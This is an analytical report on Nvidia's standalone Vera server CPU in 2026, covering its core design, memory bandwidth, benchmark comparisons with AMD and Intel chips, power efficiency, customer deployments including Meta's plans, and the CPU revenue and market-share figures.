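In tests published between May and November 2026, Vera was usually faster than x86 chips with a similar number of cores, and sometimes faster than those with many more. It did worst on programs that rely heavily on vector arithmetic. The tests compared Vera with AMD's and Intel's existing chips, but not with AMD's newer Venice.

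### A wider core and twice the memory bandwidth

The table compares one chip of each generation. Vera's figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia deep dives Vera CPU for AI data centers* and from Moore and colleagues.

| | Grace | Vera |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cores | 72 | 88 |
| Threads | 72 | 176 |
| 128-bit vector units per core | 4 | 6 |
| Second-level cache per core | 1 MB | 2 MB |
| Shared cache | 114 MB | 164 MB |
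| Maximum memory | 480 GB | 1.5 TB |
| Theoretical memory bandwidth | 546 GB/s | 1,229 GB/s |
| Rated power | Up to 250 W, including memory | 250 to 450 W |

Before a core can carry out an instruction, it has to decode it, turning the binary code into operations for its arithmetic and memory units. Vera's Olympus core can decode ten instructions per cycle. Moore and colleagues put the sustained rate at six operations per cycle for Grace's core and eight for AMD's Zen 5 core.

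A wide core is only useful if it has enough instructions ready to run, so Olympus relies heavily on prediction. Its branch predictor guesses which way a program will go at each decision and can handle two jumps per cycle. Olympus also uses value prediction, which guesses a value before it arrives from memory. Suppose a program keeps reading a setting that is almost always zero. The core can assume zero, run the instructions that need the value, and check the guess when the real value arrives. If the guess was wrong, the core has to redo the work.

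Olympus also has several prefetchers, which load data into the cache before the program requests it. One, the graph prefetcher, handles data in which one item contains the address of another. In *NVIDIA's Vera Whitepaper Has a Thread Loose*, Cozma and Lam (2026) consider value prediction one of the core's more unusual features, but the graph prefetcher less novel, because Intel has shipped a similar mechanism since at least 2022. AMD used a simple neural branch predictor as early as 2012.

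*NVIDIA Vera CPU Is Architected For The Agentic AI Era* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports Nvidia's claim that all this lets Vera complete 50% more instructions per cycle than Grace. The larger second-level cache may matter as much to Meta's very large web application. Olympus has the same 64 KB of first-level instruction cache as Grace's core, but its second-level cache can hold more of the remaining code close to the core.

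Vera has 32 memory channels, like Grace, but each is four bytes wide instead of two, and the memory is faster:

32 × 4 bytes × 9,600 million transfers = 1,229 GB/s

Dividing by the number of cores gives each core's share:

- Vera: 1,229 ÷ 88 = 14.0 GB/s
- Grace: 546 ÷ 72 = 7.6 GB/s

The measured figures were lower, at 12.4 GB/s per core for Vera and 6.2 GB/s for Grace, but the ratio was about the same. When only a few cores are busy, each can use far more bandwidth. Moore and colleagues measured 726 GB/s using only 12 of Vera's cores, or about 60 GB/s per core. Meta's ordinary work would probably leave much of Vera's bandwidth unused, as it already does on x86 servers.

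The memory modules may be more useful to a company like Meta. Unlike Grace's fixed memory, Vera's comes on eight removable modules called SOCAMM2, so a buyer can choose between 256 GB and 1.5 TB and replace a module that fails. Cozma and Lam note that x86 servers can still hold more memory, on sticks that are easier to replace, but these take up more space and use more power. Tom's Hardware gives Nvidia's figure for the power use of Vera's memory as 30 to 40 watts, while Cozma and Lam give it as about 50.

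### Running two threads on one core

Unlike a Grace core, an Olympus core can run two threads at once, using a method that Nvidia calls Spatial Multithreading. Moore and colleagues describe how it works:

1. While only one thread has work to do, it can use the whole core.
2. When a second thread becomes active, the core detects this and divides nearly all its resources in half. Each thread can then decode at most five instructions per cycle, and each gets its own half of the branch predictor.
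3. The two threads continue to share the caches. An optional setting also keeps the vector units undivided until both threads use vector instructions.
4. When one thread goes idle, the other gets the whole core back.

Nvidia contrasts this with "time-slicing" on x86 chips, in which the threads supposedly take turns. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia unveils details of new 88-core Vera CPUs* repeated the contrast in March 2026. In July, Nvidia published a 45-page whitepaper with a diagram in which every stage of an x86 core alternates between two threads.

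Cozma and Lam call the diagram a major technical error. In a typical x86 core, the stages that fetch and decode instructions do choose one thread each cycle, but the execution units can work on instructions from both threads in the same cycle. Intel's version splits some of the core's buffers between the threads and lets them compete for everything else.

The two methods differ mainly in what happens to spare capacity. Suppose thread A has little to do, while thread B has many instructions ready. On an x86 core, B can use most of the execution units that A leaves free, but on Vera, B has to stay within its own half as long as A is active. Vera's method also prevents a demanding thread from slowing the other by taking all the execution units, so performance should be more predictable.

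According to xpu.pub (2026), Nvidia expects AI agents to use a primary thread for the main work and a supplementary one for management and other secondary tasks. Splitting the core equally between them doesn't seem ideal, because even a light background thread would take half the core away from the main thread whenever it ran.

In Moore and colleagues' tests, running a second thread on each Vera core made scientific applications 1.11 times as fast on average. The figure for Intel's chip was 1.05, counting only the applications that its multithreading helped. Vera gained most in Neutral, a neutron simulation that accesses scattered locations in memory and spends much of its time waiting for data. The second thread could work while the first waited, which made the program 1.91 times as fast.

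The second thread can also slow a program down. With two threads per core, a standard test called FT ran at 0.61 times its normal speed because the threads needed more data than the caches could hold. When the researchers changed the program to work on smaller blocks of data, the second thread made it run 1.13 times as fast. An operator may therefore have to test each program with and without the second thread.

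### One die and the effect on NUMA

Vera's 88 cores all sit on one piece of silicon, as Grace's do. Each chip again appears to the operating system as a single NUMA domain, while the Intel machine that Moore and colleagues used had three on one chip.

The time a message takes between cores also varies less on Vera. The slowest pair of cores took 77 nanoseconds, compared with 130 or more between chiplets on AMD's Turin. Vera's average was 17% lower than Grace's and 31% lower than Intel's. Within a single AMD chiplet, though, messages were faster than on any of the other chips.

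Nvidia's whitepaper exaggerates the problem on AMD's side, according to Cozma and Lam. It presents an AMD server as an unavoidable maze of 32 NUMA nodes, when the number is a setting that the operator chooses. The 32 probably comes from a server with two 128-core chips made of eight-core chiplets:

2 × 128 ÷ 8 = 32

Moore and colleagues ran their AMD chip as one domain. That setting presents a simpler layout to software but does not remove the delay between chiplets, so Nvidia's argument about the hardware has some merit.

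A server with two Vera chips still has two separate sets of memory, like one with two x86 chips. The size of a single die is also limited, which makes it much harder to reach the 192 or more cores that AMD can get by adding chiplets.

Vera has one memory weakness relevant to databases and caches. In a test where each read depended on the previous one, it had the longest delay of the four chips when the data exceeded 512 MB. A database that looks up unpredictable items in hundreds of gigabytes might therefore wait longer for each one than on an x86 chip. Vera was the fastest of the four when the data fitted within 128 MB, partly because the test repeated the same sequence and its prefetcher had learned the pattern.

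Nvidia, however, claims that Vera's peak delay under load is 40% lower than an x86 CPU's (NVIDIA). Both could be true, because requests queue when many cores read memory at once, and a chip with more bandwidth can clear the queue faster. Running two threads per core can also hide some of the delay, as it did in Neutral.

### The rack of 256 chips and Nvidia's speed claims

Nvidia sells Vera in servers with one or two chips, and also as a complete liquid-cooled rack with 256 of them:

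256 × 88 = 22,528 cores

At the highest power setting, the processors alone could draw about 115 kilowatts:

256 × 450 W = 115 kW

Nvidia claims a gain of up to sixfold in CPU throughput for the rack, according to Tom's Hardware. That figure depends heavily on how many chips are in the rack it is compared with. If that rack held 64 x86 chips, each as fast as a Vera, Nvidia's rack would be four times as fast simply because it had four times as many chips.

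Other racks hold more cores than Nvidia's. AMD's *Agentic AI Needs Rack-Scale CPU Performance* lists more than 27,000 cores for a rack of its existing Turin chips and more than 36,000 for a rack of Venice chips, and Arm's liquid-cooled AGI CPU rack has more than 45,000. Nvidia's rack therefore needs faster cores to outperform them.

The best evidence Nvidia offers for that is SPECrate 2026, a standard benchmark that runs many copies of a set of programs at once and scores the total work done. BEP Research gives the results for integer programs as 925 for two Vera chips and 898 for two of AMD's EPYC 9755, a Turin chip. Vera is only 3% ahead, but with far fewer cores:

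- Vera: 925 ÷ 176 cores = 5.26 per core
- EPYC 9755: 898 ÷ 256 cores = 3.51 per core

Vera is therefore 1.5 times as fast per core, which fits Nvidia's claim that it is 50% faster than its x86 competitors. But the two machines would do almost the same total work when fully loaded.

Nvidia ran the tests itself, and ServeTheHome explains that the scores officially count as estimates because the system was pre-production. To Nvidia's credit, it named the AMD chip and used the same compiler settings on both machines. But its choice of the EPYC 9755 favored Vera in a per-core comparison, because that chip spreads its power over 128 cores and runs at a relatively low clock speed. In ServeTheHome's per-core comparison, AMD's EPYC 9575F, which has 64 cores and reaches 5 GHz, beat Vera on a few of the programs, although Vera won most of them.

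Cozma and Lam also object that Nvidia picked four of the SPEC programs and called them agentic benchmarks in the whitepaper. To explain why Vera is fast, Nvidia cited ratios from the chip's event counters, which record things like cache misses, but didn't define the ratios. Its claim that Vera is 1.8 times as fast in reinforcement learning, a way of training AI models by trial and error, rests on an unlabeled chart.

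The chosen programs include a compiler, a code-analysis tool and Python, all of which a coding agent might use. But running them doesn't measure a whole agent session, which also involves sandboxes, network traffic and waits for the AI model. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Nvidia’s Vera CPU for the data center* points out that CPUs don't yet have a standard benchmark for this.

Nvidia bases its argument for fast cores on records of 163,594 agent sessions. According to Nvidia, a session is mostly a long chain of steps that have to run in order, with short bursts of work that can run in parallel. In one 33-minute coding session, the main agent spent most of the time running steps in order. Faster cores shorten the chain, but extra cores don't because its steps can't run in parallel.

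However, a server runs many agents at once. Suppose each session needs 60 seconds of CPU work in order and another 120 seconds that can run in parallel. Chip A has 100 cores. Chip B has 60 cores, each 1.5 times as fast. With only one session running:

- Chip A: 60 + 120 ÷ 100 = 61 seconds
- Chip B: 60 ÷ 1.5 + 120 ÷ (60 × 1.5) = 41 seconds

When both chips are full of sessions, chip A does as much work as 100 ordinary cores and chip B as much as 90. Chip A therefore finishes 11% more sessions per hour, even though each one takes longer. NVIDIA itself says customers should care about the number of completed sessions, which favours A in this example.

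Nvidia's better argument is that a slow session occupies memory for longer and may leave an expensive GPU waiting for the result. If memory or GPUs limit the number of sessions, B could be the better choice. Vera's value for agents therefore depends on which resources a data centre is short of.

Cozma and Lam criticize the whitepaper, but they call Olympus "genuinely formidable" and say Vera doesn't need the whitepaper's exaggeration.

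### Where Vera leads and where x86 leads

That judgement was based partly on the first public test, which Michael Larabel of Phoronix, a website that tests hardware under Linux, ran in May 2026. He compared one Vera with current Arm and x86 servers. Overall, Vera was 10% faster than the 64-core EPYC 9575F, 1.55 times as fast as Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P and 1.63 times as fast as Grace, according to Cozma and Lam. The tests included code compilation, Python, Java, file compression, video encoding and some databases (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's Vera CPU tested in common Linux benchmarks*), and were closer to ordinary server work than most tests of Grace had been.

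But Nvidia decided which kinds of program Phoronix could run and banned monitoring of power and clock speed. Larabel also had only one day with a pre-production system. HotHardware's *AMD Claims 256-Core Zen 6 EPYC CPU Smokes NVIDIA Vera* adds that the comparison with AMD left out AMD's fastest 128-core chip and its 192-core chip.

Moore and colleagues tested a Vera engineering sample from Nvidia against one Grace chip from the Isambard 3 supercomputer, a 96-core AMD Turin and a 96-core Intel Granite Rapids. The two x86 chips were in machines rented from Amazon's cloud. The researchers used the same compiler and open-source mathematics libraries on all four chips.

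In six scientific applications, Vera was 1.89 times as fast as Grace on average, and Granite Rapids was 1.72 times as fast. The table gives some of the individual results, using the better of one or two threads per core where the researchers tried both.

| Program | What mainly limits it | Vera compared with Grace | Fastest of the four chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CloverLeaf, fluid flow | Memory bandwidth | 2.76 times | Vera |
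| OpenFOAM, fluid flow | Memory bandwidth | 2.20 times | Vera |
| CP2K, forces between atoms | Several factors | 1.68 times | Vera |
| CASTEP, properties of materials | Matrix arithmetic | 1.43 times | Granite Rapids |

Vera's largest gains were in programs that stream a lot of data from memory, as expected from its measured bandwidth, which was 2.42 times Grace's. It also did well in programs where cores communicate a lot or read data in irregular but repeated patterns.

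The x86 chips were faster in the programs that rely most on vector arithmetic. Granite Rapids was 1.65 times as fast as Vera in Gromacs. Turin was 2.38 times as fast in miniBUDE, which tests how molecules fit together. Turin's vector instructions work on 512 bits at a time and Vera's on 128, so Vera needed nearly four times as many instructions per core. Nvidia may not mind this weakness much, because customers can run many such programs on its GPUs.

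A few of the results may overstate Vera's advantage. The x86 chips were unexpectedly slow in a standard arithmetic test called EP, where their cores were busy only 53% to 61% of the time, and the researchers couldn't find out why. Granite Rapids also did badly in miniBUDE because the compiler used 256-bit vectors instead of 512-bit ones.

The memory comparison with AMD needs even more caution. The rented Turin reached only 332 GB/s. The Turin servers that Phoronix tested in October had 12 memory modules per chip, running at 6,400 million transfers a second. If each module carries eight bytes at a time, as ordinary server memory does, the theoretical limit is:

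12 × 8 bytes × 6,400 million = 614 GB/s

The Intel server in the same tests used faster memory modules, with a limit of 845 GB/s per chip. Vera's 1,229 GB/s is 2 times AMD's limit and 1.5 times Intel's, but Moore and colleagues measured larger ratios of 3.3 and 2.

Those October tests compared two Vera chips with two of each x86 chip. The Vera server had 176 cores and the EPYC 9755 and Xeon 6980P servers had 256 each, but Vera was still the fastest overall, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA Vera показал превосходство над чипами AMD и Intel в HPC-бенчмарках* (2026). Vera also ran at 3.2 to 3.3 GHz, compared with peaks of 3.9 to 5.0 GHz for the x86 chips, so each core did a lot of work per cycle.

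TweakPC's *NVIDIA* reports that AMD still won some individual tests. In OpenFOAM, Vera beat Intel's chips, but whether it beat AMD's depended on the data set. All the tests used scientific programs, many of which need a lot of memory bandwidth, so the overall result is probably of little use for predicting how Vera would perform in web servers.

Later that month, Tom's Hardware ran a broader set of tests on a standalone Vera server, covering Java, databases, encryption and video encoding as well as scientific work. Vera was the fastest chip in Python and had the most memory bandwidth. Its bandwidth was much higher than even that of a server with two Intel Xeon 6 processors (Roach, 2026, *Nvidia and Oracle bring Vera CPU instances online in multi-gigawatt deployment*).

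The Python result may be a good sign for Meta, whose web pages run on PHP, another language in which many decisions are left until a program is running. But it is only a hint, and Meta's own benchmark suite would be a better test, because an earlier Arm chip did well on a standard benchmark and then fell far behind on Meta's programs.

Vera's results could still improve as programmers adapt their software. Nvidia said in November that tuning could raise performance by up to 39% (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia claims Vera CPU can gain up to 39% performance boost*). Moore and colleagues also expect better results in programs like CASTEP with a mathematics library made for Vera. Intel and AMD offer tuned libraries for their chips too, so Vera would not necessarily catch up.

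### What testers measured for power

In Phoronix's October tests, two Vera chips drew 842 watts on average and 1,044 watts at their peak. According to ServerNews, two EPYC 9755 chips drew a similar amount, two EPYC 9575F chips slightly more, and Intel's pair close to a kilowatt. Since Vera was the fastest overall, it did more work per joule on average than these x86 chips in the scientific tests. TweakPC also reports that Vera led in performance per watt in several measurements.

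Peak power works out to 522 watts per chip, although Nvidia rates Vera at no more than 450. The reading may have included memory, or the chips may have briefly exceeded their rating. If the readings for the x86 chips excluded memory, Vera's real advantage is larger than the measurements show.

Meta would also want to know whether Vera is more efficient than the Grace servers it already has. The sample that Moore and colleagues tested had a limit equivalent to 450 watts, compared with Grace's 250:

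1.89 times the speed ÷ (450 ÷ 250) = 1.05

By this rough estimate, Vera does only 5% more work per watt than Grace. The true figure could differ, because the chips may not have drawn their full rated power, and Grace's rating includes memory while Vera's may not. Vera would probably also be more efficient at a lower power setting, as Grace is.

Even so, the estimate suggests that Vera improves on Grace mainly in speed per chip rather than work per joule. Meta would need fewer servers for the same job, saving space and equipment, but its power bill probably wouldn't fall by nearly as much.

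### The comparison with Venice

AMD's Venice is Vera's most important rival for new purchases, but the published comparisons of the two chips are estimates by Nvidia and AMD, and each company's method favours its own chip.

AMD modelled a rack with 100 kilowatts of power. It estimated each server's power from the processor's rating and the other components, worked out how many servers the rack could power, and multiplied that number by the performance of one server. AMD did not have a Vera, so it multiplied its Grace results by 1.63, the average gain in Phoronix's May tests, as Tom's Hardware's *AMD fires back at Nvidia* explains. With a Vera rack scored at 1, AMD puts a rack of Intel's Xeon 6980P at 1.46, one of its own 192-core Turin at 2.37 and one of Venice at 3.30.

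A single multiplier is crude, because Vera's measured gain over Grace ranges from less than 1.5 to more than 2.7 times, depending on the program. The result for Venice also looks too high next to a later figure. For its own comparison, NVIDIA used a SPECrate 2026 score of 2,070 for Venice, based on AMD's results. Against Vera's 925, that gives:

2,070 ÷ 925 = 2.24

This matches AMD's claim of 2.2 times for a single 256-core chip, so the score is probably for a server with two of them. To turn a lead of 2.24 times per server into 3.30 times per rack, AMD would have to fit almost 50% more Venice servers than Vera servers into the same 100 kilowatts. That seems unlikely for a chip with nearly three times as many cores. AMD's rack model also used other programs, which may explain part of the gap.

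Nvidia instead compares the chips per core and claims that Vera is up to 1.5 times as fast as Venice in four workloads. NVIDIA had only the overall Venice score, so it estimated the separate results by assuming that Venice has the same strengths and weaknesses as Turin. The overall scores give a smaller lead:

- Vera: 925 ÷ 176 cores = 5.26 per core
- Venice: 2,070 ÷ 512 cores = 4.04 per core

Vera is 1.3 times as fast as Venice per core by this measure, but Venice does more than twice as much work per chip, so the two companies' headline claims are less contradictory than they sound.

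AMD also makes versions of Venice with fewer, faster cores. It estimates that each core of the 64-core version is 27% faster than a Vera core, and each core of the 96-core version 11% faster. If the second estimate is right, the 96-core chip would beat Vera both per core and in total:

96 × 1.11 ÷ 88 = 1.21 times the throughput

Such a chip would be a serious problem for Nvidia because customers could get fast cores without leaving x86. But AMD's figure for Vera again comes from a model, and power and price could change which chip is the better buy.

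## Who bought standalone Vera in 2026, and where Meta's 2027 plan stands

Nvidia launched Vera on 16 March 2026, a month after it announced the Meta partnership. By late October, Oracle's cloud customers could rent servers with standalone Vera chips. In November, Nvidia reported that Meta planned to expand its use of Vera CPUs, but gave no quantity or date.

### From the launch to servers that customers can rent

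At the launch, NVIDIA (2026) said that Vera was in full production and that partners would sell systems in the second half of the year. It listed Alibaba, ByteDance, Meta and Oracle among the customers working with it to deploy the chip. Scientific centres, which had been the main visible buyers of standalone Grace before Meta, were also interested. The Texas Advanced Computing Center had tried six of its applications on Vera and planned to offer Vera servers to its researchers later in 2026.

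In May, Ian Buck personally delivered the first Vera systems to Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Oracle. These were probably samples for testing, with some publicity value, rather than the start of large deployments. SpaceXAI was still evaluating the chip, according to NVIDIA (2026), and Anthropic's head of compute called it "a promising part of the ecosystem".

Oracle went further and said it planned to deploy hundreds of thousands of Vera CPUs, beginning in 2026. If that means at least 200,000, and all of them go into Nvidia's CPU racks:

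200,000 ÷ 256 = about 780 racks

200,000 × 88 = 17.6 million cores

However, Oracle did not say that all the chips would be standalone. It also runs Vera Rubin racks, whose host CPUs may count towards the total.

In the summary of its next release, on 31 May, Nvidia listed Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI as planning to adopt Vera. Further down, it wrote that they were "exploring" Vera and that Anthropic was "evaluating" whether to add it. The weaker wording is probably more accurate, because the three companies had received their first servers only about two weeks earlier.

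The same release announced standalone Vera servers from Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro, which sell to ordinary businesses as well as cloud companies. HPE gave details of its model in June and planned to sell it from the autumn. In an interview for the trade publication CRN (Steven Burke, *HPE’s Big Nvidia Vera CPU Bet*, 2026), HPE's John Carter promised a price competitive with x86 servers. He also liked that Nvidia was aiming at particular kinds of work, such as AI agents, rather than the whole server market. He thought earlier Arm servers had failed because they tried to do everything.

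In August, NVIDIA (2026) announced that SpaceXAI, which had been evaluating Vera, "will deploy" it for its agents, but did not say how many chips or when. Two days later, in NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Colette Kress said NVIDIA was already shipping Vera to Oracle and SpaceXAI and would start shipping it to AWS that quarter.

AWS designs its own Graviton CPUs and rents them to Meta, but it still agreed to take Vera, partly in systems with Rubin GPUs and partly as standalone chips. Kress said the agreement covered 2 million GPUs but did not say how many CPUs, much as Nvidia had done with Meta in February. Buck delivered the first Vera server to AWS at the end of August.

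Roach reports that standalone Vera was generally available on Oracle's cloud by 28 October, meaning that customers could rent it without joining a trial. This is better evidence of a working deployment than a delivered sample or a plan, but it does not show how many of the planned chips Oracle had installed.

In November NVIDIA also announced a version of its Vera rack for scientific computing, with networking suited to large simulations.

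The table shows how far each of the main customers had got, based mostly on Nvidia's own statements.

| Customer | Known deliveries or tests | Latest stated position | Number of Vera CPUs given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle | First system in May, shipments under way by August | Renting standalone Vera to customers since October | Hundreds of thousands planned |
| SpaceXAI | First system in May, shipments under way by August | Will deploy Vera for agents | None |
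| AWS | First server in August | Will deploy Vera both standalone and with GPUs | None |
| OpenAI | First system in May | Building with Vera | None |
| Anthropic | First system in May | Evaluating Vera, as of May | None |
| Meta | Tests on some workloads by February | Planning expanded deployment | None |

### How Nvidia described Meta's plans

The March release's wording about Meta was nearly as cautious as the February release's. Working with Nvidia to deploy Vera could mean anything from testing the chip to preparing a data centre for thousands of servers. Meta was not on a separate list of companies "planning to deploy" the chip, but that list covered cloud service providers, and renting out servers is not Meta's main business.

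Nvidia's 31 May release did not name Meta or Alibaba, both of which were in the March release. This may be because Nvidia was promoting Vera mainly to AI laboratories, cloud companies and businesses that buy from server makers. Still, Meta would have been a valuable name to advertise, so its absence is slight evidence that the two companies had no large new order to announce.

Kress also did not include Meta when she named the lead partners for Vera shipments in August. But she introduced the list with "including", so Meta could have been receiving chips without being named.

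The wording changed in Nvidia's results release of 17 November, reproduced in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). According to the release, Meta plans "expanded deployment of Vera Rubin, Vera CPUs", networking equipment and other chips. Every Vera Rubin system already contains Vera CPUs, so listing them separately suggests that Meta also wants Vera in other servers. The release also names Meta, OpenAI and CoreWeave among the companies "building with" Vera CPUs.

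On the earnings call that day, Kress said Meta had adopted Vera, according to an abridged Chinese translation in 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026). She also said that people in the United States and Canada had installed Meta's Muse agent more than 10 million times within six weeks, which would add to Meta's need for CPUs.

By November, the deployment described as a "potential" in February had become a stated plan. Meta had still not publicly committed to buying a particular number of chips, and Nvidia's November statements did not repeat the 2027 target for a large standalone deployment. An "expanded deployment" could mean a few thousand standalone chips or several hundred thousand. Nvidia applied the word "expanded" to a whole list of products, so it does not prove that Meta already had Vera-only servers in regular use.

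Meta may have placed a firm order privately. Nvidia might not announce even a large order, because it would be small next to Nvidia's other sales. At $5,000 per chip, an estimate discussed below, 100,000 Vera CPUs would cost $500 million, or about 0.5% of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia earned from data centres in one quarter.

### How much of Nvidia's CPU revenue is standalone

Nvidia's most quoted figure for its CPU business is $20 billion a year, but its executives initially disagreed about what it covered. On NVIDIA's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 20 May, Kress said the company could see nearly $20 billion in "total CPU revenue" that year. When an analyst asked whether this included chips sold with GPUs, Huang replied that it was all standalone.

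Kress corrected this the next day. She told Yahoo Finance that sales of standalone CPUs and those in Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems could together reach $20 billion (Ranasinghe, 2026, *Nvidia Expects $20Bn Revenue From CPU Server Sales*). Nvidia later confirmed that the figure includes both, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyst says Nvidia poised to capture two-thirds of the x86 server CPU* (2026). Huang's answer was wrong, and quoting $20 billion as standalone revenue overstates it by an unknown amount.

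Even a separate figure for standalone Vera would need a definition of "standalone". Huang listed four uses for Vera: beside Rubin GPUs, as a standalone CPU, in storage systems, and in systems that isolate and protect data. Storage systems may also contain no GPUs, but they are not general-purpose servers like those Meta uses Grace in.

In August, Kress said that Grace had brought in more than $5 billion over the previous 12 months and that Nvidia continued to see "demand for approximately $20 billion in total server CPUs". This is weaker than her May statement, because demand becomes revenue only when Nvidia delivers the chips, and this time she gave no year.

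The full $20 billion looks difficult to reach by the end of Nvidia's financial year in January 2027. Large shipments of Vera did not start until about August. Even if Nvidia had earned all $5 billion of its Grace revenue in the first half of the financial year, about $15 billion would be left for the second half. Tom's Hardware cites a leaked Morgan Stanley estimate that large customers pay around $5,000 for each Vera in a Vera Rubin rack. At that price, Nvidia would have to sell:

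$15 billion ÷ $5,000 = 3 million Vera CPUs

Dean McCarron of Mercury Research, a firm that tracks chip sales, told Tom's Hardware in May that Nvidia could ship about 4 million CPUs in the financial year. He thought it was already on track to ship nearly that many inside its GPU systems. If he is right, standalone chips make up a small part of the $20 billion.

But his estimate looks high next to Nvidia's other figures. Nvidia had shipped only about 2.5 million Grace chips in total by the end of May. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Vera Rubin systems brought in $20 billion in the quarter to 25 October. Unlike the $20 billion for CPUs, this figure covers a single quarter and comes mostly from GPUs and other parts of the racks.

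Kress's remarks in August allow a rough estimate of how many Vera CPUs were in those systems. She put Nvidia's revenue from Vera Rubin at about $40 billion per gigawatt of data-centre power, and said a planned site of 4.25 gigawatts could hold about 1.5 million GPUs. With one Vera for every two GPUs:

$20 billion ÷ $40 billion = 0.5 gigawatts

0.5 × (1.5 million ÷ 4.25) = about 176,000 GPUs

176,000 ÷ 2 = 88,000 Vera CPUs

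88,000 × $5,000 = $440 million

This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, since the revenue per gigawatt includes networking and the planned site may use later GPUs. Still, Vera chips in GPU systems probably earned Nvidia hundreds of millions of dollars that quarter. To reach $20 billion by January, Nvidia would need very large standalone sales, a much higher price per CPU, or an extraordinary final quarter. It seems more likely that Nvidia will receive part of that money after January.

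In August and again in November, Kress predicted that total CPU revenue would more than double in the financial year ending in January 2028. Her forecast combines standalone chips with those in GPU systems, so it doesn't show how much Nvidia expects to earn from servers like Meta's. For a sense of scale, the 200,000 Vera chips in Oracle's plan would be worth $1 billion at $5,000 each, not counting the rest of the servers.

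### What could delay or shrink the deployment in 2027

Supply is the most obvious problem. In June, Chris Marriott, an Nvidia vice-president, told CRN that he saw no supply issues with Vera but expected demand to become the limit later. By November, Kress was saying that demand for CPUs far exceeded supply, according to 东方财富网.

The shortage could last through the whole period in which Meta hoped to deploy Vera. Nvidia's customers forecast in August that they would want twice as much from it in the next financial year, but Nvidia expected to have enough supply for growth of only 70%:

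1.7 ÷ 2 = 85% of what customers wanted

Kress expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least January 2028. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* that she raised the growth forecast to 75% in November. The increase helps only a little. These figures cover all of Nvidia's products, so the CPU shortage could be more or less severe than they suggest.

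If Vera chips themselves run short, Nvidia has a strong reason to put them in GPU systems first. By Kress's figures, Vera Rubin brings in roughly $113,000 per GPU, including networking and other parts. One Vera hosts two GPUs, so it supports about $227,000 of revenue, while a standalone chip might sell for $5,000. Nvidia has some flexibility because Rubin GPUs can also work with Intel processors, and Oracle plans to use some that way.

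Meta would also have to compete with Nvidia's other customers for standalone Vera. Oracle, SpaceXAI and AWS were ahead of it in the announced shipments, and Oracle alone wanted hundreds of thousands of chips. Nvidia says it charges customers uniform prices and gives priority to those whose data centres and funding are ready. Meta can pay, but if its buildings or power supply are delayed, Nvidia could supply other customers first.

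Rising memory prices could make Vera more expensive. Marriott said in June that memory supply would not hold back the launch, but in August Kress reported that memory prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and would go higher in 2027. Nvidia had arranged price increases to take effect in the quarter that begins around February 2027, when Meta might be buying. Kress did not say how much of these increases would apply to standalone CPUs. The effect could be large because a server with two Vera chips can hold 3 terabytes of memory, but makers of x86 servers have to buy memory too.

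Meta could also decide it needs fewer Vera chips if its CPUs from AMD, Arm and Amazon arrive first and work well, though a general CPU shortage would make it harder to do without Nvidia.

Nvidia's change of chief executive seems a smaller risk, since Kress said that customers and suppliers had promised their full support. Nvidia still plans to release Rubin Ultra GPUs in 2027 and a new platform, Feynman, in 2028. If Meta's deployment slipped by a year, a newer CPU might be close to release, though Meta bought Grace shortly before its replacement came out.

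## Nvidia against Intel and AMD in server processors during 2026

Intel and AMD together shipped a record number of server processors in the third quarter of 2026, and customers wanted more than the two companies could supply. Nvidia's sales of CPUs without GPUs were still small by comparison. Some analysts had expected the Meta deal to hurt Intel and AMD, because standalone Grace and Vera chips do work that could otherwise go to Intel's Xeon or AMD's EPYC.

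### How share prices moved in February

Nvidia and Meta announced their deal after the stock market closed on Tuesday 17 February, according to Invezz (2026). AMD's shares soon fell in extended trading. *Meta expands Nvidia deal to use millions of AI chips* (2026) gives the drop as about 4%, Fintool as 2.5%, and Rallies' *Meta to Deploy Millions of Nvidia GPUs, Pressuring AMD's Data Center Prospects* as 1.5%. The three sources probably took the price at different times.

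Investors were probably worried mainly about GPUs. Intel's shares were flat in after-hours trading, according to Fintool, but they should have fallen too if the main worry was CPUs, because Intel sold more server CPUs than AMD. AMD hoped to sell Meta many more GPUs, and Rallies also mentions reports that AMD's next AI accelerator might be late.

Intel's shares fell 1.3% to $46.18 on the Tuesday, in a session that ended before the deal was announced, although Parameter, a finance website, links the fall to the deal. Asianet Newsable's *Why Is NVDA Stock Up In Premarket Today?* attributes a rise in Intel's shares before the market opened on Wednesday to Nvidia's disclosure that it owned nearly $8 billion of them. By Friday they had slipped to $44.12 (YCharts' *Intel Corp. (INTC)*), 4.5% below Tuesday's close. The Meta deal may have contributed to that decline, since at least one analyst was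 publicly calling it a disaster for Intel.

AMD shares closed at $200.12 on Wednesday, their lowest close in the 27 trading days that Boerse Social lists. However, they had fallen 17% on 4 February, two weeks before the Meta announcement, so a drop of a few per cent was not unusual.

The losses did not last. AMD rose nearly 9% on 24 February, when it announced its own deal with Meta (Fortune, 2026). Intel had no part in that deal, but its shares were up 5.4% that afternoon. *Why Is Intel (INTC) Stock Soaring Today* (Omotosho, 2026) attributes the rise to the same news. By 17 April Intel was at $68.50 (Stock Alarm), 48% above its close on the day of the Nvidia announcement. Any fear investors had in February that Grace was a serious threat to Intel had faded.

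### What the market figures count

News reports often quote three research firms on the server market. Each measures something different, and only one of their measures includes Nvidia's CPUs.

Mercury Research counts the x86 processors that Intel and AMD ship:

AMD's unit share = AMD's x86 server CPUs ÷ (AMD's + Intel's x86 server CPUs)

*AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market* (Lilly, 2026) reports that AMD's share of x86 server processors was 35.5% in the third quarter of 2026, which leaves 64.5% for Intel. Nvidia's CPUs use the Arm instruction set, so the calculation excludes them. If AMD sells 355 chips and Intel 645, and Nvidia then takes a tenth of each company's sales, AMD's share is still 35.5%, although both companies have lost business.

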